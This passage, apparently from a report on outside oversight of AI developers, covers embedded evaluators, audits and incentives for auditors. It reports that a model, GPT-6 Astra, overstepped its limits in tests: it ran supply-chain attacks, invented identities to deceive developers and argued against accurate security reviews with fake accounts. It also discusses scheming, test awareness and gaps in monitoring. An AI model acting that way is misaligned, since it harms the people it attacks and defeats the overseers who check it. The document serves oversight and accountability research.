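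AISI published *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* on 28 September, 25 days after the release began. For the tests, AISI had switched off the filters meant to block such attacks. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), Astra completed an attack in 29.2% of runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, while the older GPT-5.5 never did. Astra invented identities to deceive software developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews.

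OpenAI knew about this when it launched Astra, though a reader who first heard of it on 28 September could easily have concluded otherwise. The system card that OpenAI published on launch day already described AISI's test, and the card's change log lists no later additions to that part. According to the card, Astra attacked targets outside its task in 60 of 499 runs (about 12%) when the instructions didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when AISI ruled out internet access more explicitly.

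OpenAI therefore knew the main finding by 3 September. The card doesn't show when OpenAI first learned of it, so the finding may have come in time for a real debate about the launch or only in time to be included in the card. It also isn't clear why the rate in the card is lower than the one AISI published later. AISI may have used different scenarios or counted attacks differently, so the two figures don't show that Astra got worse.

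At launch, OpenAI said Astra was better aligned than Sol. In one of OpenAI's own tests, Sol attacked forbidden systems planted near its target in 55.4% of runs, and Astra never did. AISI later found that Astra did worse than Sol in its supply-chain test. The card gives no AISI figure for Sol, so it doesn't show whether OpenAI had seen that comparison when it launched Astra.

Both results may be right, since a model can leave one kind of forbidden target alone and attack another. Astra's reasoning often included the possibility that AISI's environment might be simulated, and sometimes correctly identified mistakes in it. If Astra attacked only because its reasoning treated the targets as simulated, the test is weaker evidence of how it would behave on real networks. AISI was still running experiments on this question when OpenAI released the model.

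The card lists no change that OpenAI made to Astra or its launch because of AISI's finding. OpenAI did extend its monitoring for misaligned behaviour to all outside use of Astra with tools, but said this was because of its experience using the model internally. AISI acknowledged that OpenAI's standard safeguards are designed to block the attacks it saw.

The finding was public on launch day, but only far into a long document. *Safety overview* (2026), the shorter summary OpenAI published that day, doesn't mention it. Within days, Gooding's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* pointed out that the launch announcement had also left it out. By the time AISI's own post brought wider coverage, customers had been using Astra for more than three weeks, and critics could at most influence later decisions, such as who got access to its strongest hacking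 abilities.

### Why testers get repairs more often than refusals

The developer in the earlier decision rule gains $100 million by releasing now and would bear $2 billion of the loss from a serious accident. Suppose a tester's finding raises the developer's estimate of the chance of such an accident from 1% to 6%. Its expected loss is then $120 million, which is more than it would gain, so it won't release the model as it stands.

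Suppose that a repair, including a short delay, costs $5 million and lowers the chance to 1.5%. The expected loss falls to $30 million, and the developer expects to gain $65 million by repairing the model and launching it. It would cancel the launch only if the repair cost more than $70 million.

A tester's finding can persuade a developer to make a repair even if it isn't serious enough to stop the release. If the finding raises the estimated chance of an accident from 1% to 2%, the developer expects to lose $40 million and would still release. But the same $5 million repair is worth making if it brings the chance back to 1%, because that cuts the expected loss by $20 million.

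Testers can also prove that a fault exists more easily than they can prove that a model is beyond repair. An engineer can repeat an attack and see whether the fix stops it. To argue against releasing the model, a tester would have to show that no practical fix was good enough, probably after a few days with the model and without seeing its training records.

These repairs can leave the developer too confident, because the 1.5% is its own estimate. If the true chance after the repair were 5.5%, the expected loss would be $110 million, and the launch would be a mistake even by the company's standards. Testing the repaired model again would help catch such an underestimate. OpenAI had AISI test its safeguards over several months, whereas the published record of Apollo's work on Claude Opus 4 covers only the early version.

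Developers sometimes hold back a model, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* recounts a Wall Street Journal report of 28 September, in which Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authority and communicating what it had done. According to the report, the decision was based on internal tests. AISI's post appeared the same day, so the publicity it attracted cannot have prompted the decision. OpenAI had known for weeks that AISI had seen the previous Astra exceed its authority. That may have led OpenAI's staff to examine the next one more closely, but OpenAI hasn't said so.

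### When two rivals tested each other

OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in June and early July 2025 and published their findings on 27 August. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Each company relaxed some of its safeguards so the other could see how the models themselves behaved.

The testers had rare expertise, and each company found faults in the other's models. Anthropic found GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 more willing than its own models to cooperate with simulated misuse. OpenAI found that the Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the questions in one test of factual accuracy, while its own models declined far less often but made more mistakes. Competitors have an interest in finding fault with each other, although each company also knew that the other was about to publish a report on its models.

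The findings could not affect the original launches, because all the models were already public. The newest, the two Claude models, had gone on sale on 22 May, before the testing began. The findings could still lead to repairs or change the next model. OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August, after the tests but before the reports came out, and said it improved on several of the weaknesses Anthropic had looked for, including sycophancy. OpenAI had been working on sycophancy since its trouble with GPT-4o that spring, so it might well have made those improvements without Anthropic's help.

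## Evaluators working inside the companies

Embedded assessors work with a developer's internal systems and staff, usually in its offices. They can examine how the company trains, monitors and uses its models long before a launch, so they can get better evidence than almost any other outside critic. Their agreement with the company determines what they may examine and what they may tell the public.

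### From scope to follow-up

The evaluators and the developer first agree on what the assessment will cover. Charnock and colleagues recommend that it answer at least three questions about the AI a company uses internally: whether monitoring catches harmful behaviour by agents, whether security controls and permissions confine those agents, and whether the models are aligned.

Suppose evaluators want to check a developer's claim that it would notice an agent trying to reach the internet without permission. With access to the infrastructure, they can stage harmless attempts on the real systems and see which ones the monitors flag. They can also ask on-call staff how they respond to flags, and read incident logs to see what happened after earlier ones. Evaluators need all of these sources because a company's written procedure may differ from what its staff do.

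Evaluators also need to test the whole process of monitoring and response, because losses at each step compound. If monitors cover 95% of agents' activity, flag 90% of the harmful actions they cover, and staff respond in time to 80% of those flags, the company will stop 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.80, or about 68%, of harmful actions. The company could accurately report in its system card that its monitors flag 90% of the harmful actions they cover, even though nearly a third of all harmful actions got through.

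An assessment can last for a fixed period, run until the evaluators have answered agreed questions, or continue indefinitely. Charnock and colleagues prefer continuous assessments because developers keep changing their models, tools and monitoring. A fixed deadline is easier to plan for, but it may discourage evaluators from pursuing something unexpected in the last week. A developer that decides each time whether to invite evaluators may do so mostly when it expects a good result. Unannounced visits would help, but they are hard to arrange for people who need vetting, company laptops and supervision.

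The evaluators first give their findings to the developer's staff, who can point out factual errors and request redactions. Charnock and colleagues recommend that the evaluators keep control of the text, say whether any redaction affects their conclusions, and publish a detailed report at least every three months. They also want the developer to make a senior employee formally accountable for the response, and serious or unresolved concerns to go to the board or another oversight body. The developer should then publish which recommendations it will adopt and report on its progress. Evaluators who are still inside the company can check whether the fixes work.

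Charnock and colleagues also discuss an exit clause, which would let a developer block the findings as long as the public still learned the purpose and dates of the assessment. The clause might persuade a nervous company to take part, and publishing the dates would limit the harm from blocked findings. Suppose ten companies host assessments and three go badly. The developers block those three reports, and a fourth developer blocks a good report to protect a real trade secret. Readers would see only six good reports, but from the published dates they would know that four more assessments had taken place and could ask about them. If they suspected bad results, they would be right about three of the four.

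### The first engagements

The first embedded assessment of an AI developer's internal systems took place at Anthropic in March 2026. One METR staff member spent three weeks attacking part of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor and secure its own agents, and METR reported several new vulnerabilities. According to Charnock and colleagues, Anthropic acted quickly on some of the serious findings. METR's public report describes no formal procedure to follow if Anthropic had refused to act, and the two organisations had only a tentative plan for a follow-up.

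In July and August, METR and Redwood Research investigated how OpenAI's agents had behaved during the Hugging Face breach. Two METR employees and one researcher from another nonprofit initially spent two days on site, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). OpenAI invited them back twice, for a total of six days. Charnock and colleagues say the extra visits let the evaluators clarify how OpenAI had compiled the data and address gaps in earlier drafts. The evaluators also asked for a fuller set of transcripts.

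The evaluators could not send requests to the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data. They also had far more material than three people could read, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered much less reliable than human researchers. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, later wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand.

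METR and Redwood also reviewed OpenAI's monitoring in a separate exercise from 21 July to 11 August. At both companies, the evaluators found weaknesses that the company had missed. They had not verified OpenAI's fixes, so outsiders had to take the company's word that the fixes worked.

The evaluators' findings led to repairs, but none of this work is known to have delayed a release. OpenAI said it temporarily slowed model development after the breach, at great cost, but it attributed the slowdown to the breach itself. It began releasing Astra on 3 September, soon after the investigation, which concerned other models.

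METR has also reviewed companies' documents without embedding anyone, and this work shows that an evaluator can see confidential material and still disagree in public. In February 2026 Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or a less capable Anthropic model, automating research and development. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which drew on unpublished material, concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its case. METR (2026) published the original review and an updated version in May, and expected Anthropic to revise its public report as the update anticipated. METR had apparently got Anthropic to improve its argument, but Opus 4.6 had already launched in February.

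An evaluator's right to publish can vary between projects with the same company. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta gave METR confidential information for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* and let it publish without their approval, although METR removed some supporting details without marking each omission. But in June, METR (2026) disclosed that its post about GPT-5.6 Sol had needed OpenAI's approval, as its report on GPT-5 had the year before. For the breach investigation, OpenAI could redact any non-public information except an agreed description of the engagement's scope and terms.

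### From the September pledges to signed terms

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company to hosting an outside review team without waiting for its rivals. The team would have ongoing access, desks in Anthropic's offices, company laptops, and permissions comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic could redact information that was commercially sensitive, legally privileged, important for security or confidential to a third party, but could not remove findings just because they were unfavourable. The same day, Sam Altman of OpenAI promised independent evaluators employee-like access. Elon Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella expressed general support.

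OpenAI soon began to add conditions. On 22 September it set out four areas for outside assessors to examine and seven principles for their work. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company wanted time to fix the problems assessors found before the findings were published. This is normal for security flaws, since an attacker could exploit a published flaw before the company repaired it. There is less reason to delay publishing a finding that, for example, a company's tests are too weak to support its claims.

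In October Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, with Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, leading the work. The Tom's Guide article *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that evaluators would be able to observe training, speak with staff, and examine how Anthropic builds and deploys its models, with access comparable to an employee's. This access is close to what Amodei had promised. But Anthropic will pay Accenture directly, and the two companies already run a joint business group. Anthropic was also discussing pilots with nonprofits that would use their own funding.

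In its 16 November announcement, OpenAI named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro reports that OpenAI linked the assessments to its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement from September. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a commentary by the blogger thezvi, quotes the company's plans for each organisation.

Apollo will test four claims: that training did not reward models for subverting safeguards, that demanding tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. Transluce will examine the quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests.

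METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that the company's tests and monitors may have missed. It can set its own priorities, but only within that run. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this was narrower than METR's proposal, which called for a broad survey of misalignment. The two have agreed only provisionally on another assessment of OpenAI's monitors.

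Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings. It will help OpenAI monitor and debug training runs, mainly to benefit OpenAI's researchers, and will publish some findings.

The table compares METR's two completed engagements with the two new ones whose terms are the most detailed.

| Engagement | Team and length | Scope | Access, including staff and messages | Publication and redaction |
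|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic, completed | 1 person, 3 weeks | Part of the monitoring and security for internal agents | On-site use of those systems | Public report with sensitive information redacted |
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, completed | 3 people, 6 days on site | Agents' behaviour in the Hugging Face breach | Transcripts and answers to questions, but no use of the model involved | Public report, but OpenAI could redact anything non-public beyond an agreed description of the engagement |
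| Apollo at OpenAI | 6 people, 4 months | Whether models try to subvert safeguards | Selected models, training checkpoints and records, and approved staff, but no internal messages | Two public reports; OpenAI can request redaction of confidential evidence, but not of a finding just because it is unfavourable |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Number of people not stated, 6 weeks | OpenAI's own alignment tests | A handful of models, selected tests, many transcripts and some researchers, but no internal messages | Transluce controls the text; OpenAI can request redaction of non-public information; nothing on models that OpenAI only uses internally |

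Apollo will have far more time than METR and Redwood had. Six people working for four months can put in roughly 500 working days in total, compared with 18 on site for the breach investigation.

Apollo is also under an unusual restriction: it cannot publish what an employee says in conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This protects OpenAI from rumours and misunderstandings, which are a real danger when visitors hear only part of a technical argument. But it may also keep an employee's warning out of the report if the only supporting evidence is in records that Apollo can't see. Apollo can at least tell readers when OpenAI has refused to confirm something, and explain how that limits its conclusions.

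### What critics object to

The main complaint is that OpenAI delivered less than Altman had promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's Slack messages. If an OpenAI employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Von Arx thought access to employees mattered because they can tell evaluators what the evaluators are missing.

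Three former OpenAI safety researchers also saw the terms as a retreat. OpenAI had dismissed them in October, accusing them of breaking its rules on sensitive information, so they had a grievance, but they had also worked closely on the Hugging Face investigation. One of them, Mikita Balesni, wrote that in his last week he watched outside assessors negotiate over small improvements in access. He asked colleagues why they were negotiating when Altman had already promised employee-like access, and nobody had a good answer. According to thezvi, all three warned that the structure made it easy for OpenAI to hide whatever it wanted.

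Mother Jones objected that OpenAI could often approve the members of an assessment team and choose which staff they spoke to, and that each organisation had different terms. The magazine's parent company has sued OpenAI, but the assessors' own announcements support much of the magazine's account. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

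Thezvi was more positive, calling the assessors credible and the investigations valuable. But he pointed out that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. Critics need that information to hold a company to its safety framework. The Midas Project, for example, could not settle its dispute with OpenAI over GPT-5.3-Codex from public documents, but an evaluator with access to the internal records might have been able to.

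OpenAI told NPR that no standards yet existed for embedded evaluations and that it expected to deepen these relationships. It also said that assessors could ask to speak to employees not on the approved list, and that it had a process for giving assessors statements about things they had learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's frontier assurance work, said the company was already giving assessors deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

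Companies have good reasons to be careful about sharing internal messages. A channel about safety tests may also contain personal information and business plans, and staff who know that outsiders are reading it may take difficult conversations elsewhere. Some of OpenAI's promised expansion is also fairly specific. After the six-week pilot, OpenAI and Transluce plan about eight weeks of work in early 2027, with more models, deeper access to the tests, and information about how test results affect release decisions.

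The lack of standards is a weaker excuse. OpenAI was right that nobody had agreed on a binding standard, and Anthropic has acknowledged that questions of access, reporting and funding remain open. But Altman had already said what level of access OpenAI would give, and the company could have provided it without an industry standard. Evaluators had also published their proposals two months before the announcement.

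### Comparing the terms with the evaluators' standards

More than 100 researchers and leaders of organisations signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*, an open letter dated 18 September 2026. The Forum represents testing organisations, which stand to gain from better access and funding, but many academics also signed, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton. The letter sets five conditions, and Anthropic and OpenAI fall short on different ones.

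The letter asks for evaluators to be meaningfully independent of the developer. They should control their own reports, have no other significant business with the company, and accept no payment that depends on their findings. Transluce largely meets this standard because it controls its report and takes no payment, although OpenAI covers its computing costs and provides equipment and workspace. Appointing Accenture conflicts with the standard because the firm has a significant business relationship with Anthropic. Goodfire's independence is also doubtful, since The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying it for more than $5 billion, and thezvi thought its assignment looked like contract work. Goodfire reportedly turned the offer down, which suggests some independence.

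OpenAI comes closest to the condition on differing expertise, because it chose four organisations that use different methods to examine different risks. But the letter also calls on companies to let evaluators say how their conclusions differ from one another's and from those of the company's staff. Because the four organisations each study a separate question, they may have little to disagree about.

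The letter would allow redactions only to protect intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security and public safety, and only for a limited time. OpenAI can ask Transluce to remove intellectual property and "other non-public information", which could cover nearly everything an embedded evaluator learns. Transluce can say publicly if the restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions. It will also give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board, which satisfies much of the letter's demand for unfiltered communication with a company's overseers.

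Even a narrower redaction right could lead to disputes. Amodei proposed letting companies remove commercially sensitive information but not unfavourable findings. A finding that a model is hard to control may well be both, because it could drive customers away. The evaluator and the company would then have to agree on why the company wanted to remove it.

The letter also asks for protection against retaliation, including reasonable safeguards against lawsuits and enough secure funding for evaluators to survive an unflattering report. Transluce's summary of its terms mentions no such protection. Charnock and colleagues suggest a contractual promise not to sue evaluators for good-faith work within the agreed scope. A developer may also have legal worries, because a court can order companies to hand over outside reviews. After a data breach at the American bank Capital One, a federal court ordered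 the bank to hand over a report by its own security consultant. OpenAI announced its assessors in the same week that California sued it, so it had reason to consider whether a court might order it to hand over their notes.

The last condition is that evaluators get the same access as the company's own highly privileged employees, including candid one-to-one conversations with staff. OpenAI's terms, which gave limited access to mostly independent organisations, clearly fail this test. Anthropic's promise to give Accenture, a business partner, broad access appears to meet it.

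Jacob Steinhardt, Transluce's chief executive, signed the letter in a personal capacity. Two months later, his organisation accepted much less from OpenAI. That was probably sensible for a first pilot, since an evaluator that refuses every imperfect offer learns nothing, but it also shows how little bargaining power evaluators have.

One of Apollo's own two principles is that outsiders should assess training as well as the finished model. A post listed in Apollo Research's *All Science Papers* argues that testing the final version is not enough to assess scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own goals while appearing to follow instructions. A model may show worrying behaviour halfway through training and then stop showing it, without having lost the tendency. Charnock and colleagues cite a study of o3 in which the share of cases where the model mentioned being tested rose from 2%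 to more than 20% during one stage of training. An evaluator with only the final version would see the higher figure but not what had raised it.

Apollo therefore wants outside assessors to see intermediate versions of the model, its training tasks and rewards, and how the developer responded to warning signs. Apollo's agreement with OpenAI covers much of this, including training checkpoints, relevant training data and records of how staff intervened. But OpenAI provides "selected" models and checkpoints, so Apollo could still miss worrying behaviour that appeared between two of them.

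The other principle is "meta-transparency", which Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes as the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. Apollo calls OpenAI's agreement to this an essential part of the pilot. The right lets readers distinguish an assessment that found no problems from one in which Apollo couldn't look in the right place, though it doesn't give Apollo any more evidence. OpenAI may withhold information because of security risks, intellectual property or technical difficulty, so readers will need Apollo to explain those limits.

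### Whether evaluators can hold up a release

None of the published terms lets an evaluator delay a release, and none requires the developer to answer an evaluator's findings before launching. Inspectors in some other industries have this kind of power. In the United States, a meat producer can slaughter animals for human food only while a federal inspector is present. The government also keeps at least two resident inspectors at every nuclear plant. But these inspectors work for the government under laws that bind the companies, whereas an AI developer invites its evaluators and can let the contract run out.

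Transluce's best route to delaying a release is through OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee. The committee will receive Transluce's full findings, and Transluce can raise concerns with it directly if OpenAI's executives do not resolve a dispute over access, redactions or other conditions. The committee oversees release decisions for OpenAI's board, which can reverse them, so a serious finding would reach people with authority over the release. They could still accept the company's explanation, and the public might never learn about the finding.

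The ban on publishing results about internal-only models makes outside pressure even less likely. If Transluce found a serious fault in a model that OpenAI planned to launch the following month, it could tell the company and the committee, but it couldn't tell customers, journalists or regulators in its report. Those groups could otherwise press OpenAI to act on the finding. Before the launch, any pressure would have to come from the committee, if it chose to apply it.

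Apollo's four-month assessment is longer than the roughly 110 days between major model releases, so OpenAI could launch a new model during it. Transluce's pilot was due to start only in early December, and neither organisation could have finished by then. Charnock and colleagues see an advantage for developers in evaluating training while it runs, because this doesn't delay a release. That may help persuade companies to take part, but it also means they can launch without waiting for the results.

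A developer can have its own reasons to wait for the results. Take the developer from the earlier decision rule, which stands to gain $100 million from the release and lose $2 billion in an accident. Suppose it sees a 70% chance that its model is sound, in which case the chance of an accident is 1%, and a 30% chance that the model is flawed, in which case the chance is 10%. The overall chance of an accident is 3.7%, so the expected loss is $74 million. The developer therefore releases the model, for an expected net gain of $26 million.

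Now suppose that an embedded evaluator can tell the developer for certain whether its model is sound or flawed. The developer will release a sound model, for an expected gain of $80 million, and hold back a flawed one, for no gain. Since the model has a 70% chance of being sound, the developer expects $56 million before it learns the answer. That is $30 million more than it would expect without the evaluator, so it should be willing to lose up to $30 million by waiting for a finding before the launch. A later finding can still help it withdraw or repair the model, but can't prevent an accident that has already happened.

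Real evaluators are less certain than this, which lowers the value of waiting. The people who would bear the rest of the loss might want the developer to wait even if the delay cost it more than $30 million. A rule requiring developers to answer evaluators' findings in writing before each launch would help these people without giving evaluators a veto. The developer could still disagree with a finding, but it would have to record its reasons before deciding, and courts or regulators could later compare those reasons with what it knew. Charnock and colleagues want developers to publish their responses to evaluators' recommendations, which would provide much of this record, but they don't require the response to come before launch.

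### Dependence and too few people

Evaluators who spend months in a company's offices may come to sympathise with its staff, and some may hope to work there one day. In CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, Professor Suresh Venkatasubramanian of Brown University raised the related question of who pays the evaluators. Taking no money from the developer removes one source of pressure, but a nonprofit that has built its reputation on inside access still has a lot to lose if the company doesn't invite it back.

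Other industries deal with this partly by rotating inspectors and restricting where they can work afterwards. Some senior American bank examiners, for example, must wait a year before taking a paid job with a bank they have supervised. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes protocols on conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods. Such rules are a greater burden in a small field. An organisation with only a few people who understand a developer's training systems can't easily replace them every year, and forgoing job offers from the leading companies for a year is a large sacrifice for a researcher. Charnock and colleagues suggest a less burdensome safeguard, in which the evaluators' colleagues outside the company periodically review the findings.

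Small teams also limit how much evaluators can check for themselves. If the three people who investigated the Hugging Face breach had read transcripts for eight hours a day over their six days, at two minutes per transcript, they would have read 4,320. If they had found no problems, the rule of three would have put the upper bound on the frequency of problems at about one in 1,440 transcripts. Apollo's six people, reading at the same speed for a combined 500 working days, would read 120,000 transcripts and, if they found no problems, could lower the bound to one in 40,000. But they would have no time left for experiments or interviews, and an agent's transcript can take much longer than two minutes to read.

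Evaluators will therefore keep relying on AI to sort through the evidence. If they use a model from the company they are assessing, it may share the blind spots of the model under investigation, so they will need to check its work by reading a sample themselves. With more computing power they could analyse more transcripts, but they would have no more people to judge the results.

Embedded work may also draw people away from other kinds of scrutiny. Few organisations are qualified to do it, and Charnock and colleagues expect some to move staff from testing models before release. An organisation with one biology specialist might have to choose between placing that person inside one company for four months and testing several companies' models before release. Growing demand should eventually bring more people into the field. Until then, a developer could host a thorough assessment of its training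 and still release its next model with less outside testing than the last.

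## Formal audits and who pays for them

None of OpenAI's four embedded assessments will check whether the company follows its own safety rules, which is what an audit would ordinarily do. Accountants have audited company finances for more than a century, but audits of AI developers are new, and nobody has settled who should choose the auditors or pay them.

### What an audit adds to a test

An auditor collects evidence to check a company against its own claims or an outside standard, reaches a conclusion, and says how much confidence readers can place in it. Brundage and colleagues define an audit as a systematic process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technology and claims, to give assurance that its information is accurate or that it meets the relevant standards. A model test, by contrast, produces a measurement. If a tester reports that a model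 solved 40 of 100 hacking exercises, readers have to decide for themselves whether that number is worrying.

Suppose a developer promises not to launch a model above a certain danger level until its safeguards stop 95% of test attacks. An auditor would examine the test results, check that customers got the same safeguards the company tested, and find out who approved the launch and what they had read. The auditor might conclude that the company kept its promise, but with only moderate confidence, having had time to repeat only some of the attacks. The model could still be dangerous if stopping 95% of attacks was not enough.

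An auditor can also assess one model correctly but misjudge the company. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error and give several examples. Staff may be using a riskier internal version of a well-guarded product. The company may loosen a filter a week after the auditor leaves. A model that refuses harmful requests in a chat window may carry them out when it has tools and a long task. A thief could copy the weights from a poorly protected research server even if the public product is secure. They therefore want auditors to examine the whole company, including its computing hardware and how its managers make decisions.

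### Four levels of assurance

Financial auditors distinguish "limited" from "reasonable" assurance, and Brundage and colleagues similarly propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). The costs in the table are their own rough estimates.

| Level | Length and cost | Access | Example of a conclusion | What the auditor could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months, $300,000 to $600,000 | Requests to several versions of one system, with filters on or off, plus a few internal documents and interviews | In three weeks of testing, the auditor found no evidence that the system could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack | Abilities that take skill to bring out, gaps between documents and practice, any deliberate concealment |
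| AAL-2, moderate | Several months, $1 million or more | A partial view of the internals of key systems, samples of training logs, decision records, past incidents, staff in several departments | The auditor reproduced the company's tests and confirmed that it followed its release rules for this launch | Problems outside the sample, hidden training runs, sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years, several million dollars a year | White-box access to all models, and authority to examine any system or decision | The company has no undisclosed training run above an agreed size | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself |
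| AAL-4, very high | Continuous, several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident records, hardware checks and short-notice inspections by several independent teams | The company kept to agreed restrictions, even allowing for attempts to evade them | Entirely new methods of evasion |

An audit at either of the lower levels can catch mistakes and carelessness, but the auditor has to assume that the company isn't lying. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. In January 2026 they thought AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible. Several of them work for organisations that could carry out such audits, so they stand to benefit if the idea is widely adopted, although they are candid about how much a cheap audit would miss.

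They counted an earlier METR review of an Anthropic risk report among the first audits at AAL-1. Apollo's four-month assessment at OpenAI resembles an AAL-2 audit in its length and some of its access, but it covers one kind of misbehaviour, while an AAL-2 auditor would look at the company's practices more broadly.

The level describes the auditor's confidence, not whether the result is good or bad, so an auditor could be highly confident that a company's safeguards are poor. If a company withholds evidence without adequate justification, Brundage and colleagues want the auditor to draw an adverse inference, as financial auditors do, and count the refusal against the company in the conclusion. Apollo can tell readers that OpenAI withheld something, but readers have to work out for themselves what the refusal implies.

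### When a company hires its own auditor

A company that hires its own auditor can also replace it, so the auditor has a reason to please the company even though other people rely on the report. Brundage and colleagues cite Enron and Wirecard, two companies whose auditors failed to stop enormous frauds, as warnings about auditors who get most of their revenue from a few large clients. Auditors of frontier AI have only a few potential clients. A firm that audited five developers would lose a fifth of that business if one left.

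Invented figures can illustrate how strong the temptation to be lenient could be. Suppose an auditor makes $200,000 a year in profit from a developer that would normally keep it for five years, or $1 million in total. If an unfavourable report creates a 50% chance that the developer will switch auditors, honesty costs the auditor an expected $500,000. Now suppose a regulator repeats one audit in five, always detects leniency in the audits it repeats, and imposes penalties that cost the auditor $2 million. The expected cost of a lenient report is 20% of $2 million, or $400,000, so the auditor still does better by being lenient.

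The regulator could check more audits, raise the penalty for false reports, or stop developers from choosing their auditors. If the developer can't switch auditors, the auditor loses nothing by reporting honestly, and even a small chance of being caught is enough to deter a false report.

Real auditors also care about their reputations and consciences, and most would resent the suggestion that $100,000 would change a conclusion. But an auditor can write a lenient report without lying, by choosing an easier test, accepting an explanation a little too quickly, or describing a serious fault as an area for improvement.

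### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Some of the best evidence about this conflict comes from Gujarat, a state in western India that required certain polluting plants to hire a private auditor every year to measure their emissions and report to the state's pollution regulator. Each plant chose and paid its auditor. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment to change this, and published the results in 2013 as *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*.

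Of the 473 plants in the experiment, 240 stayed under the old system and 233 came under new rules. For the plants under the new rules, the researchers assigned auditors at random, and a central fund paid each auditor a fixed fee. Independent technical staff then repeated a random sample of the auditors' readings. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate. The researchers took repeat readings at plants under the old system too, so they could check how accurate ordinary audits were.

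Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates (soot and dust), when the true figure was 59%. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. Under the new rules, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Some auditors worked under both sets of rules at the same time and reported more honestly under the new ones, so the improvement can't have come only from removing dishonest auditors.

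The plants also cut their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations compared with the other group, roughly equivalent to a typical plant moving from the 50th percentile to the 42nd. The dirtiest plants made most of the cuts. They probably had the most to lose from an accurate report, because the regulator could close plants for serious violations.

The experiment had a dramatic effect on the reports but only a modest one on pollution. Because it changed several rules at once, it is unclear how much of the improvement came from random assignment, the central fund, the repeat readings or the bonuses.

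### What would carry over to AI

A central fund would be the easiest part to copy. Illinois already charges each large developer a share of the cost of administering its new audit law, described below. A state could collect auditors' fees the same way, although Illinois does not.

Random assignment is harder with so few qualified auditors, since a lottery might send a specialist in biological weapons to examine a company's network security. A regulator could instead draw at random from a short list of teams with the right skills and no financial tie to the developer. The selection would be less random, but it would still prevent developers from choosing a lenient auditor.

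Repeat checks pose the most difficult problem. Two competent technicians who measure emissions from the same chimney should get nearly the same number, in accepted units, and the law sets the limit. AI safety has no agreed unit, and each developer sets its own danger limit. Two good teams may test the same model with different tasks, tools and amounts of computing power and get very different results, as AISI and OpenAI did when they tested Astra for attacks on forbidden targets. A second team's disagreement therefore doesn't show that the first team was dishonest or careless.

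This weakens the threat that kept Gujarat's auditors honest. If the auditor in the earlier example has a randomly assigned client and a fixed fee, they have no reason to flatter the developer but could still save $150,000 by skimping on the work. If the regulator repeats one audit in five and always recognises a poor one, skimping costs an expected $400,000, more than it saves. If the regulator recognises only a quarter of the poor audits it repeats, because there is no agreed measurement, the expected cost falls to $100,000, less than skimping saves.

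Some parts of an AI audit are much easier to repeat than others. A second auditor can check whether the company ran a promised test before the launch date, whether the right committee saw the result, and whether the model on sale is the one staff tested. These questions have definite answers, so a regulator that wanted to copy Gujarat's repeat checks should probably start with them. But an auditor who answered them all correctly might still not know whether the model was safe.

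The researchers also had 473 plants, enough to compare averages and see whether honest audits reduced pollution. Nobody can run a comparable experiment on a handful of frontier developers, and the catastrophes that matter most are hopefully too rare for anyone to learn from them which auditors were right.

### New York City's missing audits

New York City has tried compulsory audits for a different kind of AI. Since July 2023, Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated tools in hiring or promotion to have an independent auditor check the tools each year for bias by race and sex. The employer must publish a summary of the results and notify job applicants.

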